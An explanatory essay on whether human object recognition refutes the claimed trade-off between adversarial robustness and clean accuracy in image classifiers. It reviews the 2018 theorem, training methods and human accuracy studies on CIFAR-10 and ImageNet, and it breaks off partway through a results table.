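# Does human vision refute the trade-off between adversarial robustness and accuracy?

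## What the trade-off claim says and why humans are cited against it

The robustness-accuracy trade-off is a proposed limit on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Under this limit, a classifier that withstands small malicious changes to its input must make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the trade-off exists for one artificial kind of data and suggested that it might also exist for photographs. Within a year, other researchers had objected that the trade-off cannot be unavoidable, because people recognise objects in photographs well and changes of this size do not mislead them.

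### Perturbations, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

Most classifiers in this dispute are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts a network's internal parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. The trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

Two collections of images supply most of the tests. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image only 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. ImageNet, in the version for the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, has over a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one label out of 1,000 object categories.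 (About 12% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong, by the count of Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, so clean accuracy there means agreement with an imperfect answer key.)

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for anyone to see. Random noise of the same strength rarely does this. The attacker uses the network's parameters to work out which way to change each pixel.

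Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. A computer stores a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three colour values for each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of these values. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, where 1 is the full range of a value. On CIFAR-10, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a change of about 3% of the range in either direction. On ImageNet, it may become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker may change every value in the image this much at once.

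An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of a change, which an attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few. RobustBench sets this budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, enough to move each of an image's 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the budget.

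Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. This no longer holds when the budget is large enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey. No human or machine could be robust to that, so the dispute is about budgets that leave the object recognisable.

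Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For a classifier f, a test image x with label y counts only if f(x + δ) = y for all δ with norm at most ε. Checking every δ is computationally infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that these missed. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another.

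An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the error under attack as the sum of the ordinary error and a "boundary error", which comes from images that the classifier gets right but that an attack within the budget can make it get wrong. The trade-off concerns clean accuracy alone. It compares the highest clean accuracy a robust classifier can reach with the highest a classifier can reach when robustness is not required, which is different from the gap between one classifier's clean and robust accuracy.

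The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues framed as a game between an attacker and a trainer. For each training image, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10, their attacker took seven steps, changing each pixel by up to two levels per step and eight in total. A standard network, meaning one trained only for clean accuracy, reached 95.2% clean accuracy. After adversarial training, the same network design reached 87.3%, about eight points lower, with a robust accuracy of 45.8%.

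### Three claims under one name

Results like this one prompted a general claim, or rather several that share a name.

The mathematical claim is that for some data distributions, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. A data distribution specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs. Tsipras and colleagues prove the claim by constructing a distribution with non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier needs these features to be highly accurate, but relying on them makes it easy to fool.

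More data would not help in such a case. Someone who knew exactly how probable each label was for every possible input could always choose the most probable one. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on that distribution. It still errs on inputs that could belong to either class. Because it labels each input without regard to nearby inputs, its answer may also change over a tiny distance, as it does for the distribution in the 2018 theorem.

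How much accuracy robustness sacrifices depends on the distribution, and some recent theoretical results are more favorable. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study two-class problems with classifiers of any form. They prove that the best robust classifier's decision boundary stays close to the Bayes-optimal one, within a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε where the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. The result assumes that the more probable class changes cleanly at the boundary. It bounds the distance between the two boundaries, not the number of misclassified images, and the constant varies with the distribution, so robustness could still greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed ε.

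The image claim is that recognising objects in natural images is one of the cases where robustness and accuracy trade off. Nobody has proved or disproved it, because nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy seen in practice may be inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) deny the claim outright in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

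The training claim is that present training methods lose clean accuracy when they gain robustness. The eight points above are an instance of this. Someone can accept the training claim and reject the image claim, as Yang and colleagues do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had already distinguished two possible causes of the trade-off, the task itself and the structure of current classifiers. If the image claim is true, every training method will eventually run into the trade-off. But even if every method so far has run into it, the cause may still be the methods.

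### The human argument

Nakkiran considers the possibility that robust image classifiers do not exist, but briefly rejects it because people appear to be such classifiers. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) opens with the same conflict between the theorems and human vision, and concludes that the usual definition of a perturbation is at fault. The clearest recent statement of the argument is in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), which regards the human visual system as proof that classifiers with high robust accuracy are possible. The argument has two premises about people and two inferences.

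1. People classify natural images accurately.
2. Small perturbations do not change people's answers.
3. So a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.
4. So the trade-off is not inherent in natural images.

Premise 1 alone contradicts none of the three claims, since all sides agree that accurate classifiers exist. Premise 2 alone doesn't contradict them either. A program that answers "frog" to every picture never changes its answer under attack, but it scores only 10% on CIFAR-10, whether or not the images are perturbed. The argument depends on combining the premises in step 3, which requires the same classifier to have both properties on the same task.

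Even then, step 3 can count against only the image claim, by way of step 4. It cannot refute the mathematical claim, because a theorem about an artificial distribution stays true whatever people can do with photographs. It cannot refute the training claim either, because human vision did not come from adversarial training on labelled photographs, and knowing that human vision exists is not enough for an engineer to build a copy. Prach and Lampert accept the human argument, but they construct problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and learning it from a realistic amount of data is infeasible.

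One impossibility theorem does apply to people. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) consider every way of sorting all possible images of a given size into classes. They prove that in any class holding at most half of those images, a small change can move nearly every image into another class. They imagine a person in a room who labels whatever a monitor shows and keeps a record of past answers, so that the same image always gets the same label. This arrangement is a classifier, so the theorem applies to it. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, their formula implies that over 99% of the images in such a class can be moved into another class by changing about 630 of their 150,528 colour values.

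The theorem weakens the human argument less than it seems to, because it gives every possible image equal weight, while a benchmark uses photographs, which are a minute part of that space. It also concerns larger perturbations than the benchmarks do. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the corresponding ℓ2 perturbation is about 3.7, and at the RobustBench budget of 0.5 the theorem imposes no limit. The theorem also doesn't involve accuracy, so strictly it does not describe a trade-off.

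There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt the two premises. Prach and Lampert support premise 1 by noting that people supply the labels used to measure everyone else's accuracy. But a benchmark label comes from an annotation procedure, and a person looking at a test image may well disagree with it. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the argument from human vision and replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

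*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) takes the firmest position on premise 2. It holds that the human visual system has no known adversarial examples in the proper sense, and that visual illusions and ambiguous pictures do not count. The word "known" matters because robust accuracy is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget. An attacker finds bad perturbations for a network by reading its parameters, and nobody can read a brain that way. Elsayed and colleagues therefore say only that if the brain were conclusively known to resist a class of perturbations, it would be an existence proof for machines. Their experiment found that perturbations made for networks do sway people who see an image only briefly. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, discusses human performance alongside the trade-off hypothesis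 and leaves the question open.

### What a counterexample must show

The move from step 3 to step 4 requires a definite meaning for "accurate". The image claim allows robust classifiers to be fairly accurate. Even on the distribution in the 2018 theorem, a classifier can score 95% both on clean inputs and under attack, though the theorem rules out 99% on both. The trade-off predicts that a robust classifier will have somewhat lower clean accuracy than the best non-robust one. To refute the image claim, a classifier must be robust at a stated budget and also match the clean accuracy of the best non-robust classifier on the same task.

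Strictly, to be a counterexample, a robust network would have to match the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is unknown for photographs. The best standard network provides a lower bound on that accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with standard ones and reports a best clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The most robust network in that comparison at the 8/255 perturbation budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it is not a counterexample.

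A person who labeled 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and never changed an answer under any perturbation within that budget would be far more robust than any network in the comparison, but would still fall 5.5 points short on accuracy. This result would give the objectors some support. It would show that near-complete robustness on this task need not lower accuracy by more than six points, since no classifier can exceed 100%. The image claim would survive in a weakened form, because robustness would still come with some loss of accuracy.

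The requirement of "the same task" also applies when the classifier is a person. The labels must come from the same list, and ImageNet's list includes categories such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" that typical people may not be able to identify, as Elsayed and colleagues note. Viewing time must match too. They showed each picture for about 70 milliseconds, short enough that people made mistakes even on unaltered images, so a robustness score measured this way cannot be paired with a clean score from unhurried viewing.

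## The 2018 theorem that robustness can cost accuracy

In 2018 many researchers expected adversarial training to improve clean accuracy as well as robustness, because they saw it as an extreme form of data augmentation. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore changes that don't affect the label. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training did raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with the full training sets the robust networks generally had lower clean accuracy than the standard ones.

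On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. The standard network reached 92.2%, and adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. One possible explanation was that the robust networks had not been trained on any unaltered images, so the researchers tried batches that were half clean and half perturbed. At 8/255 this raised clean accuracy to 84.7%, but robust accuracy dropped from 41.9% to 37.6%. On MNIST, small budgets did not lower clean accuracy, which was 99.3% for the standard network and 99.4% for a network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

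Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found a related pattern among networks not trained to resist attacks. They measured how much an attacker had to change an image to make each of 18 ImageNet networks, designed between 2012 and 2017, give a chosen wrong answer. AlexNet, the oldest, had 56.9% accuracy on unaltered images and required the largest change. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, required a much smaller one. In their fitted curve, the required change falls linearly as the logarithm of the error rate falls, and it is more than three times as large for AlexNet as for NASNet.

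That curve describes only six of the 18 networks, the ones with the best available combinations of accuracy and robustness. Low accuracy did not guarantee robustness, since the small network MobileNet-0.50-160 scored only 59.1% and was still among the easiest to fool. The attacks also succeeded almost every time on all 18, so Su and colleagues were comparing more fragile networks with less fragile ones. Because networks with different designs differ in many ways, a correlation among them can't show that accuracy caused the fragility.

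### A distribution on which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to know whether the loss came from the training method or could lie in the data. They answered with an artificial classification problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers from which a classifier must guess the label:

- The first number, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
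- Each of the other d numbers, the weak features, is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when noise shifts it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the average has about 99.9% clean accuracy.

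Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then points to the wrong class as reliably as it pointed to the right one before, and the classifier's robust accuracy is about 0.1%. Each weak feature varies by about 1 from example to example, so a shift of 0.06 in any one of them would be very hard to notice.

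A classifier that uses only the strong feature does not have this weakness. The attacker can turn a +1 into 0.94 but cannot change its sign, so this classifier scores 95% with or without an attack. The Bayes-optimal classifier combines both kinds of feature but relies mostly on the average of the weak ones. Its accuracy is about 99.95% without an attack, and the same attack cuts this to about 0.6%.

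Perhaps a cleverer rule could keep most of the accuracy and most of the robustness. The 2018 theorem limits how far this is possible:

**If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most δ × p/(1 − p).**

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%. The strong feature alone achieves this, so the limit cannot be lowered there.

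The proof needs only the attack just described. Subtracting 2ηy from every weak feature gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the distribution they normally have in a −1 example, and vice versa. Say that the weak features "point to" the class whose distribution they follow. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where the strong and weak features point to the same class. Let B be the rate at which it predicts the class the strong feature points to when the weak features point to the other class.

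On clean data the weak features always point to the right class. The classifier therefore errs at rate A when the strong feature is right and at rate B when the strong feature is wrong:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong class. When the strong feature is right, the classifier answers correctly only by siding with it, which happens at rate B. When the strong feature is wrong as well, the classifier answers correctly only by going against all the evidence, at rate A:

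robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

B has p/(1 − p) times as much weight in the second equation as in the first. A has no more weight in the second than in the first, because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

In the example, the two kinds of feature conflict on 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%, a fifth of 95%.

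The argument applies to every classifier on this distribution, whether or not it is a network, and regardless of the training method or number of examples. That includes a person labelling the lists of numbers by any method. Someone who labelled 99% of the clean lists correctly could not label more than 19% of the attacked ones correctly. If people can exceed that limit on photographs, then photographs at that budget do not behave like this distribution.

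The condition ε ≥ 2η is essential. With a budget of 0.01 in the example, the attacker can lower the mean of the weak features only from 0.03 to 0.02, and the averaging classifier keeps 97.7% robust accuracy alongside its 99.9% clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.03, its robust accuracy falls to 50%. So even for this distribution, whether robustness requires giving up much accuracy depends on how the budget compares with the strength of the weak features. No one knows how the two compare for photographs, and Yang and colleagues later disputed that photographs have this structure.

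A second theorem compares ordinary and adversarial training of a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a linear classifier, on this distribution. It assumes the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). Ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p. This resembles the results on CIFAR-10.

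Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained a standard classifier on only the most correlated pixels and then gradually added others, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. The experiment supports their account for linear classifiers on digits, but it did not test deep networks on photographs.

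### Their answer to the argument from human vision

Tsipras and colleagues reply to the human argument in two steps.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" suggests that people score below networks on some benchmarks because people ignore brittle features that the networks use. If so, a person would be like the classifier that uses only the strong feature in the artificial distribution, which is robust and fairly accurate but scores a few points below the best. Human vision would then be an example of the trade-off.

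This is a possible reading of the human scores, and Tsipras and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. People could also score lower for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness, such as tiredness or unfamiliar categories. Lower human accuracy is necessary for their explanation but doesn't establish it. (The measurements themselves, some of which come from a single person labelling images by hand, need separate treatment.)

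They then grant the objection. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some benchmark, present networks may still rely partly on non-robust features for their performance. Adversarial training would stop them from using those features and so reduce their accuracy. This reasonably defends the training claim, but they give up the image claim by allowing that the loss is avoidable in principle.

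### TRADES: the trade-off as a training method

Zhang and colleagues gave engineers a way to adjust the trade-off. They started by splitting the error under attack into natural error, their term for ordinary error, and boundary error.

An even simpler distribution than the one above shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of width ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier has a natural error of 0%. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker who can move inputs by ε raises that classifier's error to 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example is somewhat artificial even by the standards of this literature, because the attacker moves the input to a place where the other label is correct.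 Researchers have disputed whether changing the answer in that case should count as an error.

Their training method, TRADES, minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the network's output can move when an attacker perturbs that image within the budget, and does not use the correct label. The method of Mądry and colleagues uses only the perturbed image and its correct label. On the alternating distribution, one extreme setting of TRADES's weighting parameter produces the Bayes-optimal classifier and the other produces the constant classifier.

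TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where a group of earlier defences reached at most about 47%. It was also the basis of the winning entry among roughly 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest in attacking and defending image classifiers.

The success of TRADES is weak evidence for the claim about images. Its division of error into two parts is arithmetic and holds for any classifier, including one for which both parts are zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound on the error under attack is as tight as possible, but the proof shows this only for some distribution, which need not resemble photographs. TRADES does show that trainers can choose between different balances of clean and robust accuracy, but a better method might improve both.

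### Looking for non-robust features in photographs

The artificial distribution has weak features because its inventors put them there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that most of the same researchers designed to find out whether photographs have them too. In this paper, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number, and it is useful if that number correlates with the label.

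The test had to be indirect because nobody can list the features a deep network uses. The researchers took each training image, picked a new class for it, perturbed it until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the new class. To a person, the images look almost unchanged and have the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

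The fresh network learned something useful for real photographs and did much better on them than it would have if adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. The table gives clean accuracy on the original test images. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
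|---|---|---|
| Original images, original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Here every image carried the label of the next class on the list, so CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs were labeled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs frogs and score close to zero on the true labels. The fresh network scored 43.7% on the true labels and matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible shapes.

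As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated this version with perturbations made against a robust network, because those perturbations should contain few non-robust features. The fresh network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. With little to learn from the perturbations, it had learned to match the visible content of the images to the shifted labels, classifying dogs as frogs, for example.

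In another experiment, the researchers built new training images that kept, as far as possible, only the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. So changing the data alone produced some robustness, but far less than adversarial training did. The 21.9% figure may also be too high. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built training images in a similar way, tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, and measured only 12.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

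The relabelling result has held up better. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects comments from outside researchers. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but reproduced the result independently, and no attempt to replicate it failed. Goh did find a small flaw in the version with random labels. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. He found no sign of this in the version with fixed labels, where robust features point to the wrong answer.

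Other comments narrowed the interpretation. Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a fresh network could learn nothing about real images, so not every perturbation exploits a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from other wrong labels, such as an earlier network's mistakes on its training images. He took this to suggest that the fresh network was copying the first one. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the fresh network copies features, but answers that these features could not work on new photographs unless they were truly predictive. It adds that the original researchers never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to the data.

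Li and colleagues raise a different doubt. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not "real" features. They trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features, using three methods that learn without labels as well as ordinary training with labels. For each method they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy that the original images gave. On CIFAR-10 the lowest ratio was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. This may well explain why non-robust features mean nothing to people. But it barely weakens the argument for a trade-off, because any feature that predicts the label can raise a classifier's accuracy, and the non-robust features did predict it under ordinary training. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this finding to medical images.

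### Useful features and necessary ones

Photographs, then, contain at least one ingredient of the 2018 theorem. The claim about images also depends on the strong feature making errors that only the weak features can correct, which the relabelling experiments do not test. In the theorem, the strong feature is right with probability p = 0.95, so it is wrong 5% of the time. If p were 1, a classifier could still learn from the weak features alone and predict the label 99.9% of the time, but it would not need them, because the strong feature would give 100% clean and robust accuracy. The theorem's bound would then no longer limit robust accuracy, because p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

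Ilyas and colleagues make the same point with a small example in which two classes differ in one robust feature and one non-robust feature. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both features and is easy to fool, while adversarial training on the same data produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. So a network's use of non-robust features doesn't prove that accuracy requires them. To support the claim about images, someone would have to find photographs that only non-robust features can classify correctly.

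Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a standard and a robust network image by image in *Natural Jammers*. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard network had 76.2% clean accuracy, and a robust network of the same design, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, had 63.9%. Only the standard network was right on 15.9% of the images, and only the robust one was right on 3.6%. The difference between these two figures is the accuracy lost to robust training. *Natural Jammers* concentrates on the smaller group and argues that non-robust features also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs. In a similar comparison at an ℓ2 budget of 1, filtering out fine detail led the standard network to the right answer on 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Some recovery was to be expected, however, because the standard network had got all of these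 images wrong, so any change in its answers could only help.

The 15.9% figure matters more for the trade-off. The robust features in these photographs could be misleading or absent, as the image claim requires, or the photographs could equally have robust features that this particular network failed to learn. If a person could recognise the objects in these photographs, even under attack, that would be evidence for the second explanation.

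## Where humans are less accurate than networks, 2011 to 2026

Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion supports the image claim only if people score below networks and do so because they ignore brittle features. Since 2011, researchers have measured human accuracy on the main benchmarks and found it lower than that of networks, but the size of the gap depends on who labels the images, how much they practise and what counts as a correct answer.

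### CIFAR-10: individuals and crowds

The earliest human score on CIFAR-10 comes from a weekend experiment that Karpathy (2011) describes in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*. Karpathy classified 400 images, shown one at a time, and got about 94% right, blaming the errors on images that were "really unfair". With so few images, chance could move the score by two points either way. The best programs of the time reached about 80%. Karpathy guessed that they might eventually get to 85 or 90%, but by 2015 they had reached 95%.

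Ho-Phuoc (2018) ran a much larger test in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. Sixty students labelled the whole test set, six to each block of 1,000 images. They could study the training images beforehand, had no time limit and could rest after every 50 images. Their average accuracy was 93.9%, and the best student on each block averaged 95.8%. The best of the five networks in the comparison reached 97.0%. By Bunzel's count, the best standard network now reaches 99.5%, which puts a careful individual five or six points behind.

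Less careful people are much less accurate. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports accuracies of 81.9% to 82.8% for three sets of crowdsourced labels on CIFAR-10 images, about 11 points below the students. Brittle features are unlikely to explain this gap, since both groups were human.

Crowds can also be far more accurate than individuals if enough people label each image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the CIFAR-10 test images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of the 2,571 participants labelled 200 images. The researchers excluded 14 people who had failed too many of the obvious images included as attention checks, which left about 51 votes per image. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that the most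 common vote differed from the official label on only 0.8% of the images. Taking the most common answer from about 50 people therefore gives 99.2% clean accuracy, 0.3 points below the best network.

The poll matters more than the individual scores for the image claim, because that claim is about the best possible robust classifier. The poll also puts an upper limit on how many images could require non-robust features. Voting cancels out slips and guesses, but if the features people use in an image pointed to the wrong class, adding more voters wouldn't correct the error.

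If people use only robust features, those features point to the official label on 99.2% of the test images. Non-robust features would then be needed to classify at most 0.8% of the images correctly, and robustness would have to reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point. This assumes that small perturbations do not change people's answers, which cannot be tested with clean images. People also produced the official labels, which accounts for some of the agreement.

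People disagree mostly about images of similar animals. All six students classified 7,929 of the 10,000 images correctly, and all six misclassified 29. Ho-Phuoc observed that the hardest images were not especially blurred or noisy, and that students mainly confused cats with dogs and deer with horses. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) finds the same pairs confused in the Mechanical Turk votes.

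Ho-Phuoc also found that networks beat people on images people find hard and lose to them on images people find easy. One suggested reason was that networks match details to their training images, while people try to understand the scene. The pattern is weak evidence for this, because Ho-Phuoc sorted the images by human errors. That sorting guarantees that people score 100% on the easiest group and 0% on the hardest, so any classifier that makes different mistakes would seem better than people on hard images and worse on easy ones. Still, the best network's lead was uneven, since it missed about 108 of the images that all six students got right.

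### ImageNet: from two annotators to five

ImageNet's 1,000 categories make the human task much harder. Russakovsky and colleagues built an interface that listed every category with 13 example pictures, and labelling took about a minute per image. They measured top-5 error, the share of images for which none of five guesses matches the label. The first of their two annotators practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0% against the network's 5.8%.

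| Outcome | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both human and GoogLeNet right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the human right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total | 1,500 | 258 |

The first annotator's 5.1% error rate became the standard figure for human performance, although it came from only one person, and claims of superhuman accuracy followed in early 2015.

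If the first annotator's errors had been unrelated to GoogLeNet's, both would have failed on about five images. They both failed on 30, so some images are hard for both people and networks. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 of the annotator's 76 errors to confusion between similar breeds or species, and 18 to the annotator not realising that the right category was on the list. Another 12 involved photographs with several listed objects, and four came from having too few examples of a category. About five of the 1,500 labels were wrong.

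GoogLeNet confused similar breeds or species in only seven of its 102 errors. It failed on 22 objects that were very small or thin in the picture and on 13 photographs with colour filters. The annotator made no errors of either kind. The two people also made different mistakes, so on the 204 images that both labelled, at least one was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9%.

A top-5 score is a crude measure. ImageNet includes five kinds of turtle, so anyone who sees a turtle can name all five and be sure of a correct answer. Allowing only one guess can be too strict, because it marks "desk" wrong when the official label is "laptop", even if both are in the picture. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, instead used multi-label accuracy, which counts a single guess as correct if it names any ImageNet category shown in the picture.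 To find the acceptable answers, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 images.

Five of the researchers then served as the human subjects. They trained on breeds and species they found difficult, wrote a labelling guide, and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. While labelling, they could consult 100 example pictures of every class. Their median time was 26 seconds per image, though some took up to 40 minutes. Three had reviewed the test images about a year earlier. The other two had never seen them and still outscored the best network.

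On the original ImageNet images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the people scored between 97.0% and 99.1%, and the same network scored 95.0%. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects.

Half of the 2,000 images came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original collection process. Each person's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two sets, while the networks were five to eight points less accurate on ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the human results show a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets. This applies the argument from human vision to a natural change in the data instead of an attack.

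*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the networks' apparent loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 to its larger share of photographs with several valid labels. This explains part of the drop in single-label accuracy. It should explain less of the drop that Shankar and colleagues measured, because they had already accepted several labels per image.

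Networks have since overtaken the best of these five people. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large network, made on 20,000 images with multi-label annotations. A panel of five decided that 298 of these were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official labels. For one picture of a yellow car, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and then checked what taxis there looked like, which showed that the network's answer of "taxi" was right.

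They reviewed a second network, Greedy Soups, in the same way, and compared both with the best human labeller on the 1,000 original ImageNet images from the 2020 experiment:

| | All classes | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
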